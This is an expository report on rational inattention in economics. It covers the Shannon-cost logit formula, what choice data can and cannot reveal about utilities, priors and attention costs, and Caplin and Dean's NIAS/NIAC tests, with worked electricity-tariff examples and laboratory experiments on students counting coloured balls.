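# Recovering utilities and attention costs from the choices of rationally inattentive people

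## The model: choosing what to learn before choosing what to do

Rational inattention is the economic theory that people choose how much and what to learn by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the cost of learning. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, survey its uses in explaining how firms set prices, how investors build portfolios, how employers screen applicants and how voters stay ignorant. Most of that work derives people's choices from what they want and what attention costs them. This report covers the reverse problem, in which an observer sees the choices and tries to infer the preferences and attention costs behind them. Economists face this problem when they judge whether a choice served the person who made it, and so do designers of software that learns preferences from behaviour.

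Suppose a tenant must choose between two electricity tariffs, A and B. She chooses A, although B would cost her less over the coming year. She may like A's supplier enough to pay extra for it, or she may care only about the bill and not have studied the two price sheets. Her choice is the same in both cases, but a clearer price sheet would change it only in the second.

In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959, published in 1960) developed tests for models of random choice and pointed out that these tests could not distinguish between two reasons why a person might pick now one object and now another. She may have trouble perceiving how the objects differ, or she may see the differences perfectly well and find the objects almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called the two causes perceptibility and desirability, and thought it important for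 prediction to separate them, because one can change while the other stays the same. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, builds his review of the field around this passage and finds it hard to understand why economists did so little about the problem for so long.

Part of the difficulty was defining perceptibility in a form a model could use. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, borrowed an answer from communications engineering. In his model, a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of finite capacity, with information measured as Claude Shannon defined it in the 1940s. The version below replaces this hard limit with a cost per unit of information, so a person can attend more closely when more is at stake.

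### The order of events

The *state* is the fact that determines what each option is worth and that the person does not know at first. For the tenant it is which tariff will turn out cheaper. Her *prior* $\mu(s)$ gives her probability for each state $s$ before she pays attention, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of option $a$ in state $s$. The available options, with their payoffs in each state, make up her *decision problem*. She knows the whole menu. (In a rival family of models people overlook some options altogether; here the tenant knows that both tariffs exist and lacks only the knowledge of which is cheaper.)

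Events then run as follows.

1. She chooses an information structure: for each state, the probabilities of the signals she might receive.
2. A signal arrives, she bears the attention cost, and she updates her prior by Bayes' rule to a posterior.
3. She takes the option with the highest expected utility at that posterior.

At the first step she looks ahead to the third. Her objective is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] - C,$$

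where the expectation runs over states and signals, and $C$, the *attention cost*, is the utility she gives up to acquire and process the information. A signal need not be a literal message. It stands for whatever impression she is left with after skimming a price sheet or asking a neighbour.

In older models of costly information, the modeller decides what kind of signal a person can receive, whereas a rationally inattentive person can choose any kind. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveller who does not know how fast the red bus and the blue bus are. With the same amount of information, she could learn everything about the red bus and nothing about the blue one, or learn something less precise about both. The better choice depends on the alternatives and on how much she would lose from each mistake.

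The basic model assumes that the cost of attention is subtracted from the payoff, and that information has value only through the choice it improves. It therefore doesn't cover a patient who avoids a test result out of dread, or someone who enjoys reading about electricity tariffs. Caplin discusses extensions in which people get utility directly from their beliefs.

A further simplification makes the theory usable. Suppose two different signals would both lead the tenant to sign for A. Then she is using attention to distinguish two situations in which she does the same thing, and merging the signals would lower her attention cost. So an optimal plan has at most one signal per option, and the entire plan reduces to the conditional choice probabilities $P(a|s)$, which give how likely she is to take each option in each state. The argument needs only that more informative structures cost more.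 This simplification is also why choices provide so much evidence about attention, since each option she takes corresponds to one belief she might have formed.

### Mutual information, with numbers

To go further one needs a cost function. The usual choice starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s).$$

Entropy is zero for a person who is certain. With two states it peaks at even odds, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. *Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy from prior to posterior beliefs,

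$$I = H(\mu) - \mathbb{E}[H(\text{posterior})],$$

and the *Shannon cost* is $\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the *unit cost of information*, the utility given up per unit.

Let the tenant think each tariff equally likely to be the cheaper one. Signing for the cheaper one is worth 10 to her and signing for the dearer one is worth 0. Set $\lambda = 9.1$, a value that makes $\exp(10/\lambda)$ almost exactly 3 and keeps the later arithmetic clean. If she reads just enough to be 75 percent sure whichever way she leans, her entropy afterwards is

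$$-(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25) \approx 0.562,$$

so she has acquired $0.693 - 0.562 = 0.131$ units of information, at a cost of $9.1 \times 0.131 \approx 1.19$. The table sets this plan beside three others.

| How sure she becomes | Mutual information | Attention cost | Expected payoff | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reads nothing) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 1.19 | 7.5 | 6.31 |
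| 90% | 0.368 | 3.35 | 9.0 | 5.65 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 6.31 | 10.0 | 3.69 |

Reading until certain is the worst of the four plans, even worse than reading nothing. The best plan overall is to stop at 75 percent certainty and accept the wrong tariff one time in four, as the formula below confirms.

Matějka and McKay motivate the use of entropy by supposing that a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same. The Shannon cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions she needs. This is a reasonable description of someone searching a database, but less obviously of someone trying to read a bill. Caplin acknowledges that the case for starting with this cost is its remarkable simplicity, not its inherent credibility. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other costs lead to other choice formulas.

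### The choice formula

Under the Shannon cost, Matějka and McKay proved that optimal choice probabilities satisfy

$$P(a|s) = \frac{P(a)\,\exp(u(a,s)/\lambda)}{\sum_b P(b)\,\exp(u(b,s)/\lambda)}.$$

To derive the formula, suppose the tenant becomes slightly more likely to take option $a$ in state $s$. Her expected payoff rises in proportion to $u(a,s)$, and her attention cost rises in proportion to $\lambda\ln[P(a|s)/P(a)]$, which is larger the more likely she is to take $a$ in this state than on average. At an optimum, the difference between these two terms must be the same for every option she uses in that state, or she could gain by shifting probability from one option to another. We then solve that equality for $P(a|s)$.

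The exponential terms contain the payoffs. If $\lambda$ is small, slight differences in payoff produce large differences in probability, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero she takes the best option in every state. If $\lambda$ is very large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the state hardly affects what she does and she goes by her prior. Doubling all her payoffs has the same effect on her choices as halving $\lambda$, so she reads more carefully when more is at stake.

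The other ingredient, $P(a)$, is the average probability of taking option $a$ across all states. It acts as a head start for options that looked good beforehand. This is not a free parameter. It has to agree with the conditional probabilities it helps to generate,

$$P(a) = \sum_s \mu(s)P(a|s),$$

so the prior enters here, and one generally has to solve for the averages numerically. A convenient route is to choose the averages that maximise $\sum_s \mu(s)\,\lambda\ln\sum_a P(a)\exp(u(a,s)/\lambda)$, a much smaller problem than the original one.

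The tenant's case can be solved and checked by hand. Suppose she now thinks A is the cheaper tariff with probability 0.7. The consistent averages are $P(A) = 0.9$ and $P(B) = 0.1$. When A is cheaper, she signs for it with probability $0.9 \times 3/(0.9 \times 3 + 0.1) \approx 0.964$. When B is cheaper, she still signs for A with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 \times 3) = 0.75$. Weighting these probabilities by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.9, which matches $P(A)$.

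Now raise her prior to 0.8. She signs for A without looking at anything, and $P(B) = 0$. With a head start of zero, B has zero probability in every state, however much cheaper it might be. The general test for whether an option drops out, which Caplin sets out, is that

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\frac{\exp(u(a,s)/\lambda)}{\sum_b P(b)\exp(u(b,s)/\lambda)} \le 1,$$

with equality for every option she uses. For B the sum is $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.2 \times 3 \approx 0.87$, which is below 1, so B stays out. Of a thousand such tenants all would choose A and about 200 would overpay. None of them dislikes B. They have judged, correctly given their costs, that checking is not worth the trouble.

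Adding an option to the menu can lead a person to choose one she previously ignored. Matějka and McKay describe a person choosing between a safe option worth ½ and a risky one worth 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. She takes the safe one without investigating. If she is also offered a third option that yields a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one, investigating becomes worthwhile, and when she learns that the state is the unlikely one, she takes the risky option. In a random utility model, the standard account in which choices vary because tastes vary, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

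When the options look alike beforehand the formula becomes very simple. "Alike" has a precise meaning: swapping the options' labels leaves the prior unchanged. Each of $N$ options then has average probability $1/N$, the head starts cancel, and what remains is the ordinary multinomial logit,

$$P(a|s) = \frac{\exp(u(a,s)/\lambda)}{\sum_b \exp(u(b,s)/\lambda)}.$$

At even odds the tenant therefore finds the cheaper tariff with probability $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, the best row of the table. No other feature of the prior matters. Economists had used logit for decades, usually justifying it by assuming that random noise with a particular distribution affects how people value the options. Here the same formula describes someone whose tastes never vary, and $\lambda$ is her attention cost per unit of information.

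The reduction to ordinary logit fails once she can tell the options apart in advance. Gérard Debreu's objection to logit concerned a traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, logit predicts that the traveller will take the train a third of the time. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are duplicates treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

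### Data that record the state

To infer preferences from tenants' choices, an observer needs to know which tariff was cheaper in each case. If he knew only that 900 tenants in 1,000 signed for A, he would naturally conclude that tenants prefer A, which may be wrong. *State-dependent choice data* record how often people choose each option in each state. Here, the state is which tariff is cheaper. Psychologists have collected such data since 1834, when Weber put the heavier of two weights in one hand or the other at random and asked subjects what they perceived. Economists began using them much later. The observer must know the state even when the chooser doesn't, which makes the data useful for studying inattention but hard to collect outside a laboratory.

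Here are 1,000 decisions by tenants with the 0.7 prior, in exactly the proportions that the formula implies.

| | Signed for A | Signed for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was cheaper | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| B was cheaper | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

From a table like this one can compute what a person must have believed, on average, when she took a given option. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, call this the *revealed posterior*. It is Bayes' rule applied to the data:

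$$\gamma^a(s) = \frac{\mu(s)P(a|s)}{\sum_{s'}\mu(s')P(a|s')}.$$

Of the 900 tenants who signed for A, 675 were right, so the revealed posterior at A assigns a 75 percent probability to A being cheaper. Of the 100 who signed for B, 75 were right, so the revealed posterior at B assigns the same probability to B being cheaper. Few tenants choose B, but those who do are as well informed as those who choose A.

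These are the same degrees of confidence the tenant reached when she started from even odds. The change in her prior affected only how often she ended up at each belief. Maćkowiak and colleagues list this as a regular feature of rationally inattentive behaviour, provided that the change in the prior is small and there are at least as many options as states. If a person could only use a signal of fixed quality, her posteriors would shift whenever her prior did.

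### What it means to identify something

Economists say that a quantity is *identified* if ideal, unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one value it could have. If they leave a set of values, it is *partially identified*. Small samples are a separate problem. The table would be noisier with ten tenants instead of a thousand, and collecting more data would reduce the noise, but more data of the same kind would not pin down a quantity that is not identified.

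Suppose that half of the tenants who signed for A were 60 percent sure and the other half 90 percent sure. The revealed posterior would be their average, 75 percent, and the table would look the same as if they had all been 75 percent sure. So without further assumptions, the data identify the average belief behind each choice but only partially identify the beliefs themselves. Caplin and Dean prove that the true information structure must be at least as informative as the one an observer infers from the table. If we also assume that more informative structures have higher attention costs and that people choose optimally, the data identify the beliefs. Under these assumptions, the two groups of A-signers could not exist, because they would have incurred an extra attention cost for a distinction they did not use.

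Assumptions about payoffs work the same way. Tenants choose A over B at odds of 27 to 1 when A is cheaper and 9 to 1 overall. Under the Shannon formula, the ratio of these odds, 3, equals the exponential of the payoff gap between A and B when A is cheaper, divided by $\lambda$. This identifies the gap relative to $\lambda$, but not the gap or $\lambda$ separately.

An experimenter can tell people the prior, but in the field, analysts commonly equate it with how often each state occurs, which assumes that people's expectations are right on average. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, show how much depends on this assumption. Strong results follow if the analyst knows that people's priors are correct. Otherwise, he can still recover some parts of payoffs and costs, given enough observed variation in both. He can even recover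 the prior, but if people differ in ways he cannot observe, he must assume that it is close to the true frequencies.

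## What choice data cannot separate

The tenants' choices identified a payoff gap only relative to $\lambda$, because several combinations of utility, attention cost and prior lead to exactly the same choices. An observer who knows which combinations these are can plan, before collecting data, what he must measure or assume separately.

### The scale of utility and cost

Suppose a person must guess which of two equally likely states has occurred and gains $r$ if she is right. Under the Shannon cost her odds of being right are $e^{r/\lambda}$ to 1. If she is right 75 percent of the time, her odds are 3 to 1, so

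$$\frac{r}{\lambda} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

A reward of 10 with $\lambda = 9.10$ fits this, and a reward of 1 with $\lambda = 0.91$ fits equally well. The ambiguity does not depend on the Shannon formula. Multiplying all of a person's utilities and her attention cost by the same positive number multiplies her whole objective by that number, so the plan that was best before is still best.

This hardly matters for predicting one person's choices, and economists usually fix the scale by convention, but it matters a great deal when they compare people. Suppose a second person guesses right 90 percent of the time. Her odds of being right are 9 to 1, and since $\ln 9 = 2\ln 3$, her $r/\lambda$ is twice the first person's. She may care twice as much about being right, or her attention cost may be half as large. We can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two loses more from her mistakes.

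Doubling the reward doesn't settle the scale either, because accuracy would rise to 90 percent with either a reward of 10 and an attention cost of 9.10 or a reward of 1 and an attention cost of 0.91. Adding a known amount to the reward does settle it. If these figures are in euros and the experimenter pays 5 euros more for a right guess, the person with the reward of 10 should reach 84 percent accuracy and the person with the reward of 1 should reach 99.9 percent. The observer then knows both utility and attention cost in euros, but not whether a euro matters equally to everyone.

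### Amounts common to every option

Suppose that tariff A is cheaper in mild winters and B in cold ones, and that a cold winter costs the tenant an extra 100 whichever tariff she has. Her payoffs from A and B in a cold winter then fall from 0 and 10 to $-100$ and $-90$. She still chooses exactly as before, because nothing she reads makes a cold winter less likely, so the extra 100 lowers the expected payoff of every plan equally. In the Shannon formula, the extra 100 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

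Choices therefore reveal how the payoffs of options differ within a state, but not how payoffs compare across states. Kristensen and Zhu prove that this remains true when the common amount is random, and they follow the usual practice of setting one option's payoff to zero. That is harmless for predicting choices, but an observer can't learn from the tenant's choice of tariff how much a cold winter hurts her or what would compensate her for it. Offering her other menus of tariffs would not help, since the common amount cancels in those too.

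### Tastes and prior beliefs

Tenants who sign up for A when B is cheaper may like A's supplier, or their prior may have favoured A. The Shannon formula multiplies a weight for each option, which depends on the prior, by the exponential of the option's utility, and an observer can recover only the product from the choices. An observer who assumes the wrong prior will therefore mistake some of the effect of tenants' beliefs for preference.

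The share of tenants who signed for A equals the head start only if tenants are right about how often each tariff is cheaper, so he can't infer the head start from that share alone.

He can still learn something without the prior by comparing states. The head start is the same whichever tariff turns out cheaper, and so is any liking for the supplier, so both drop out when he compares the odds of choosing A in the two states. Kristensen and Zhu use this to compute the unit cost. In the tenants' data the payoff gap between A and B moves from $-10$ to 10 and the odds of choosing A move from 3 to 27, so

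$$\lambda = \frac{10-(-10)}{\ln 27 - \ln 3} = \frac{20}{\ln 9} \approx 9.10.$$

Their general results follow the same division. They split each payoff into a part the person knows beforehand, such as a liking for the supplier, and a part she has to find out. With enough observed variation, an analyst who doesn't know her prior can recover the unit cost of attention and the part she has to find out, once he has fixed a zero point and a unit. To recover the part she already knew without restricting its form, he must know her prior, even if that prior was wrong. Otherwise he must assume a good deal about how her tastes depend on what he observes. All of these results assume that people do not differ in unobserved ways. They also require the analyst to know a lot about a real market: which observed characteristics affect tastes, which affect the uncertain payoff and which affect the attention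 cost.

*Attentional Complements* describes how dividing scarce attention between two goods can make people appear to treat them as complements, like bread and butter, when their utility function treats them as substitutes, like butter and margarine.

### Options that nobody takes

Strong tastes create a further gap in the data. Return to the tenant who thinks each tariff equally likely to be cheaper, and suppose she also likes A's supplier, by an amount $t$ that is the same in both states. Kristensen and Zhu derive the range of tastes within which a person uses both of two options. For this tenant the upper limit is

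$$t = \lambda \ln\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(3+\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\right] = 9.10 \times \ln\tfrac{5}{3} \approx 4.65.$$

Above that range, she signs for A without reading anything. Tenants with $t = 5$ and $t = 50$ then produce the same data, although the first would be better off with B whenever B is cheaper and the second never would. The range narrows as $\lambda$ rises, so the data contain the least information about tastes when attention costs are highest.

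### Knowing the cost is not enough

An observer who knows a person's prior and her exact attention cost, including its scale, but not her utility, has almost no way to check whether she is behaving optimally, even with unlimited data from one decision problem. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that the cost function rules out almost no patterns of choice. For any pattern she could produce at finite cost, and any margin of error, however small, there is a utility function that makes a nearby pattern optimal, with every choice probability within that margin of the original.

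In the guessing problem with $\lambda = 9.10$, being right with probability $q$ costs $\lambda[\ln 2 - H(q)]$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a belief that puts probability $q$ on one state. This cost is zero at $q = 1/2$ and rises more and more steeply as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, with slope $\lambda\ln[q/(1-q)]$. A person who gains $r$ from a right guess chooses the $q$ at which the slope equals $r$. An observer can therefore explain any accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 by setting her reward equal to the slope there. The reward is 10 for an accuracy of 75 percent, 20 for 90 percent and about 42 for 99 percent. For an accuracy of 25 percent it is $-10$, which means she would rather be wrong. Unless the observer knows something about what she wants, he cannot call even an accuracy of 25 percent a mistake.

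The general proof has the same structure. Let $\kappa(P)$ be the lowest attention cost at which a person can produce the choice pattern $P$. She needs to learn only enough to know which option to take, so $\kappa(P)$ is the cost of the information contained in the revealed posteriors. This function is convex, so a mixture of two patterns costs no more than the average of their costs. To see why, suppose she tosses a coin to choose which pattern to follow. If she then forgets how the coin landed and remembers only which option to take, she produces the mixture with less information than she started with.

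$P$ is optimal for a utility function $u$ if no other pattern $Q$ gives a higher payoff net of cost. Rearranged, that condition is

$$\kappa(Q) \ge \kappa(P) + \sum_s \mu(s)\sum_a u(a,s)\,[Q(a|s)-P(a|s)] \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

As $Q$ varies, the right-hand side traces a flat surface that meets the graph of $\kappa$ at $P$, and the inequality means that the surface never rises above the graph. The utilities are the slopes of this surface. Finding a utility function that makes $P$ optimal therefore means finding a flat surface that touches the bowl-shaped graph of $\kappa$ from below at $P$. With finitely many states, a convex function has such a surface at every point in the interior of its domain. With infinitely many, Lipnowski and Ravid use a theorem from convex analysis to show that there are patterns with such a surface arbitrarily close to any feasible pattern.

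The Shannon cost does rule out some patterns on the edge of the domain. Under this cost, a person who optimally takes an option in some states must take it with positive probability in every other state too. But that probability might be one in a million, and no finite data set could distinguish that from zero.

A sceptic could object that these explanations may be cheap ones. If learning were free, a person who sometimes took every option in every state could be behaving optimally only if she were indifferent among them all, and indifference would explain anything. Lipnowski and Ravid therefore give conditions under which some utility makes almost any feasible pattern the *only* optimal one:

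- More informative attention always costs strictly more.
- There are at least as many states as options.
- The person can adjust what she learns in every direction. It is enough, for example, that she could get a signal that reveals the state with some small probability and is otherwise uninformative.

The condition on the number of states is needed for posterior-separable costs, which are expected values of a convex function of posterior beliefs. The Shannon cost is one example. If there are two states and a person uses three options, she ends up with one of three beliefs, depending on which option she chooses. More than one set of probabilities over those beliefs averages to her prior. If one set is optimal, so are others, so no utility can make her choice unique.

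The result is powerful because it allows any utility function. An observer who assumes that people prefer right guesses to wrong ones can reject an accuracy of 25 percent. Lipnowski and Ravid also work out when a pattern of choices is optimal for some utility within a limited set, and under that restriction the cost function can have testable implications.

The Shannon cost can also be tested once the observer sees choices from more than one menu, because the same utilities must explain all of them. One of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples has three equally likely states and three options, $x$, $y$ and $z$. In the first state, a person offered all three takes $x$ a fifth of the time and $y$ two fifths. Offered only $x$ and $y$, she takes $x$ a third of the time and $y$ two thirds. Within each menu the options are equally popular on average across states, so under the Shannon cost the odds of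 $x$ against $y$ depend only on their payoff gap. Those odds are 1 to 2 in both menus, which implies the same gap in both. The other comparisons also agree, so the data pass a test of the Shannon cost even though the observer knows none of the payoffs.

The same data rule out a cost equal to mutual information raised to a power above 1. Under such a cost, the marginal cost of information rises with the amount she has already acquired. She acquires about 0.044 units with three options and 0.038 with two, so the same odds would imply different payoff gaps in the two menus. The data still do not identify $\lambda$, because the Shannon cost fits them at any scale.

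### What can be recovered from what

Caplin and Dean show that when the payoffs are known but there is no formula for the cost of attention, choices only bound how much more one observed way of paying attention costs than another. Choices also cannot refute the assumptions that learning more costs more and that learning nothing is free, because if any cost function explains the choices, one with these properties does too.

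*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that if the observer knows neither utility nor attention cost, a trivial explanation, constant utility with zero attention cost, fits any data. Requiring a minimum margin between chosen and rejected options excludes this case but still leaves the scale undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a related result for learning algorithms given neither a person's goals nor how she pursues them.

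In the table below, "gaps" are differences in utility between options within a state.

| What the observer knows | From one decision problem | From several |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, cost and prior | Nothing is left to recover; he can predict choices for all but a few exceptional utilities | A check on those predictions |
| Utility and prior | $\lambda$, if he assumes the Shannon cost; otherwise only an upper limit on what the observed attention cost | Bounds on relative attention costs, and a test of whether any cost fits |
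| Cost and prior | Gaps, if the cost is smooth and the person takes every option in every state; no test of the cost | The same gaps, with a test of the cost |
| Prior, and that the cost is Shannon | Gaps divided by $\lambda$, for options in use | The same ratios, with a test of the Shannon form |
| Only that the cost is Shannon | How gaps change between states, divided by $\lambda$ | Tastes and the prior as well, with rich variation and restrictions on tastes |
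| Neither utility nor the form of the cost | Nothing; indifference with free information always fits | Nothing, for the same reason |

Observing choices in several decision problems reveals different things depending on how the problems differ. Changing the stakes by known amounts provides a unit for measuring utility and attention cost, and adding or removing options lets us test a hypothesised attention cost. If an experimenter changes the prior and tells people about it, this changes how much they favour each option before paying attention, but not their tastes.

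Outside the laboratory, analysts look for a *utility shifter*, an observed variable that changes only the payoff, and a *cost shifter*, which changes only the attention cost. For a worker deciding whether to accept an online task, the wage can serve as the utility shifter and the clarity of the job description as the cost shifter. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, gives conditions under which the two shifters together identify the distribution of tastes and the unit cost of attention. The argument depends heavily on each shifter changing only the payoff or only the attention cost. If clearer descriptions also came with pleasanter tasks, the analyst would mistake part of the workers' taste for those tasks for a lower attention cost.

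The most direct evidence on utility comes from choice problems in which information takes no effort to get. If the tenant has been told which tariff is cheaper and by how much, and has understood, but still signs for the more expensive one, she likes its supplier. Researchers can then vary the price difference to find out how much that liking is worth to her.

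## Testing whether any attention cost could explain the choices

When an experimenter sets the payoffs and tells people the prior, attention cost is the only unknown. Before measuring it, the experimenter needs to check that some cost function, of any shape, would make the observed choices optimal. Some choices fail this test, although almost any choices could be explained if the observer were free to assume any utilities. Caplin and Dean found two conditions on state-dependent choice data that hold exactly when a suitable cost function exists.

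The test covers a very wide class of models, because the cost of some ways of paying attention may be infinite. It therefore applies to a person who can choose only among a few kinds of signal, or who has a hard limit on how much she can take in. It also applies to a person who learns in steps and decides after each step whether to go on.

### The two conditions

Number the decision problems 1, 2 and so on, all with the same prior, and let $P_i(a|s)$ be how often the person takes option $a$ in state $s$ of problem $i$. The condition of *no improving action switches* (NIAS) is that for every option $a$ she takes and every other option $b$ on the same menu,

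$$\sum_s \mu(s)P_i(a|s)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s \mu(s)P_i(a|s)\,u(b,s).$$

The inequality means that she could not do better by taking $b$ every time she now takes $a$. Dividing both sides by the overall probability of $a$ gives the equivalent condition that $a$ is the best option at its revealed posterior. The tenants' choices satisfy this condition. Of the 900 who signed for A, 675 got the cheaper tariff, and only 225 would have got it if they had all signed for B. If 60 of the 100 who signed for B had been wrong, those 100 would have done better as a group with A. No attention cost could explain that, because they had already borne the cost when they signed.

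The other condition compares decision problems. Let

$$G_i(j) = \sum_a \max_b \sum_s \mu(s)P_j(a|s)\,u(b,s)$$

be the highest expected payoff she could get in problem $i$ with the information that her choices reveal in problem $j$. To compute it, an observer treats each option she took in problem $j$ as a signal and finds the best response to that signal on the menu of problem $i$. *No improving attention cycles* (NIAC) is the condition that for any sequence of problems $1,\dots,J$, with $J+1$ standing for 1 again,

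$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(j+1).$$

So passing her attention strategies round from one problem to the next must not raise her total payoff.

Caplin and Dean give an example of choices that no attention cost could explain. A person chooses between two options, and two states are equally likely. In the lopsided problem, one option pays 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, while the other pays nothing in the first and 20 in the second. She picks the paying option two thirds of the time. The even problem is the same except that the 20 is replaced by 10, and she picks the paying option three quarters of the time. The table gives her expected payoff in each problem at each level of accuracy.

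| | With accuracy 2/3 | With accuracy 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided problem | 10 (observed) | 11.25 |
| Even problem | 6.67 | 7.5 (observed) |

Her observed total is 17.5. Swapping her two attention strategies would raise it to 17 11/12, so she fails NIAC. No cost function can explain her choices, because they put contradictory bounds on the extra cost of the higher accuracy. She declined the higher accuracy in the lopsided problem, where it would have earned her 1.25 more, so the extra cost must be at least 1.25. She chose it in the even problem, where it earned her only 0.83 more, so the extra cost must be at most 0.83. She does satisfy NIAS, but only just, because when she takes the option worth 10 in the lopsided problem, the other option has the same expected payoff.

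### Why these conditions are enough

The observer can test the person's attention strategy even though he never sees how she paid attention. Suppose she wrote down everything she learned before each choice, then threw the notes away and kept only a record of which option she took. That record is the strategy he infers from the revealed posteriors. It is the least informative strategy consistent with her choices, because she can always produce it from her true strategy by discarding information.

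The statistician David Blackwell proved that discarding information never raises the payoff a person can achieve in any decision problem. Discarding it doesn't lower her payoff in the problem where she made the choices, because she can still tell from the record which option to take, but it may lower her payoff in other problems. As in the earlier example, half the tenants who signed for A might have been 60 percent sure and half 90 percent sure. If a new contract were worth signing only above 80 percent certainty, the surer half could profit from it, but someone who knew only that these tenants had all signed for A would put the probability at 75 percent and turn it down.

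Anyone who chooses optimally must satisfy both conditions. For NIAS, suppose she takes $a$ after several signals. Each time, $a$ is at least as good as $b$ at the belief she holds, so it is at least as good at the average of those beliefs, which is the revealed posterior. For NIAC, let $K_j$ be the cost of the strategy she really used in problem $j$. In problem $j$ she could have used the strategy from problem $j+1$, so her payoff minus $K_j$ must be at least the payoff that strategy would have given her minus $K_{j+1}$. When we add these inequalities around the cycle, each cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves NIAC for her true strategies. Replacing those with the inferred strategies doesn't change the left-hand side and cannot raise the right, so the inequality still holds.

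The harder half of the proof runs the other way, from data that satisfy both conditions to a cost function that explains them. Caplin and Dean use a result that Koopmans and Beckmann published in 1957 about assigning firms to sites. Treat each decision problem as a firm and each inferred attention strategy as a site, and let $G_i(j)$ be what firm $i$ would earn at site $j$. If some reassignment raised total earnings, it would have to contain at least one cycle of firms whose moves raised the total, and NIAC rules such cycles out. The observed assignment is therefore the best one. Koopmans and Beckmann showed that a best assignment always comes with a set of shadow prices, in effect rents $K_j$ at which every firm prefers to stay put:

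$$G_i(i)-K_i \;\ge\; G_i(j)-K_j \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

These rents serve as the attention costs. Any strategy that never appears in the data gets an infinite cost, and NIAS guarantees that the person takes the best option at each revealed posterior.

Suppose the accuracies in the failing example were reversed, so that she was right three quarters of the time in the lopsided problem and two thirds of the time in the even one. A cost of 0 for the lower accuracy and 1 for the higher would then explain her choices. After subtracting these costs, she would get 10.25 from the higher accuracy and 10 from the lower in the lopsided problem, and 6.5 and 6.67 in the even one. Any extra cost between 0.83 and 1.25 for the higher accuracy would explain her choices, so the test also puts bounds on that cost.

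Caplin and Dean show how to replace the infinite costs with a less extreme function whenever the data satisfy both conditions. But for some data sets that satisfy both conditions, no cost function in which more information costs *strictly* more can explain the choices.

*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) proves that NIAC is a special case of an older condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Economists use that axiom to test whether any utility function could explain a shopper's purchases at different prices, by checking for cycles in the preferences those purchases reveal. The paper constructs an attention cost much as Sydney Afriat constructed utility functions from purchases in 1967.

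### Students and coloured balls

Caplin and Dean ran the test on students at New York University. Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the state was the number of red ones. The students knew how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so they could count the balls if they thought it worth the effort. Each student answered 200 questions, 50 for each of four decision problems, and received the payoff from one question drawn at random, plus $10 for showing up. In the problems with a clear right answer, they still chose wrongly 32 percent of the time.

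The first experiment varied the prize. There were 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability, and 46 students won $2, $10, $20 or $30 for a right guess, depending on the problem. In so symmetric a setting both conditions become very simple. NIAS holds if accuracy is at least 50 percent. NIAC holds if accuracy never falls as the prize rises, because for accuracies $q$ and $q'$ at prizes $r$ and $r'$ it reduces to

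$$(r'-r)(q'-q)\ge 0.$$

Average accuracy rose from 62 percent with a $2 prize to 77 percent with a $30 prize. Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of prizes except $10 and $20.

This result counts against models in which people receive a signal of fixed quality, as they usually do in signal detection theory, a standard account of perception in psychology. A student with a fixed signal would lean towards the same answer for $2 as for $30, so her accuracy would stay the same. The rise in accuracy also counts against a hard limit on information of the kind Sims first proposed, since a student already at her limit cannot respond to a larger prize. It does not exclude random utility, because if students' tastes fluctuate, a larger prize will outweigh the fluctuations more often, and accuracy will rise even if no one attends more closely.

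To rule out random utility, Caplin and Dean added an option to the menu, following an example by Matějka and McKay in which a new option makes investigating the state worthwhile. Students could first choose between a safe option that paid $23 in either state and a tilted option that paid $21 with 49 red balls and $25 with 51. The two payoffs differed by only $2 in each state, so counting the balls was hardly worthwhile. Three further problems added a bold option, which at its most extreme paid $40 with 49 red balls and nothing with 51.

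When there were 51 red balls, students took the tilted option 23 percent of the time without the bold option and 39 percent of the time with its most extreme version. About half of the students individually showed a significant increase. No random utility model with fixed information allows a new option to make an existing one more popular. Students were also better informed when they took the tilted option with the extreme bold option available. The revealed posterior probability of 51 red balls at the tilted option rose from 57 percent to 75 percent.

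The remaining experiment tested whether 24 students paid attention where it mattered most. There were 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, so it was easy to tell the low numbers from the high ones but hard to tell 29 from 31 or 69 from 71. In some problems, a right answer paid $10 for one of these pairs and $1 for the other. In others, it paid the same amount for both. When the stakes differed, students were right 73 percent of the time for the $10 pair and 65 percent for the $1 pair. The pooled data satisfied all six inequalities that NIAC implies here, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

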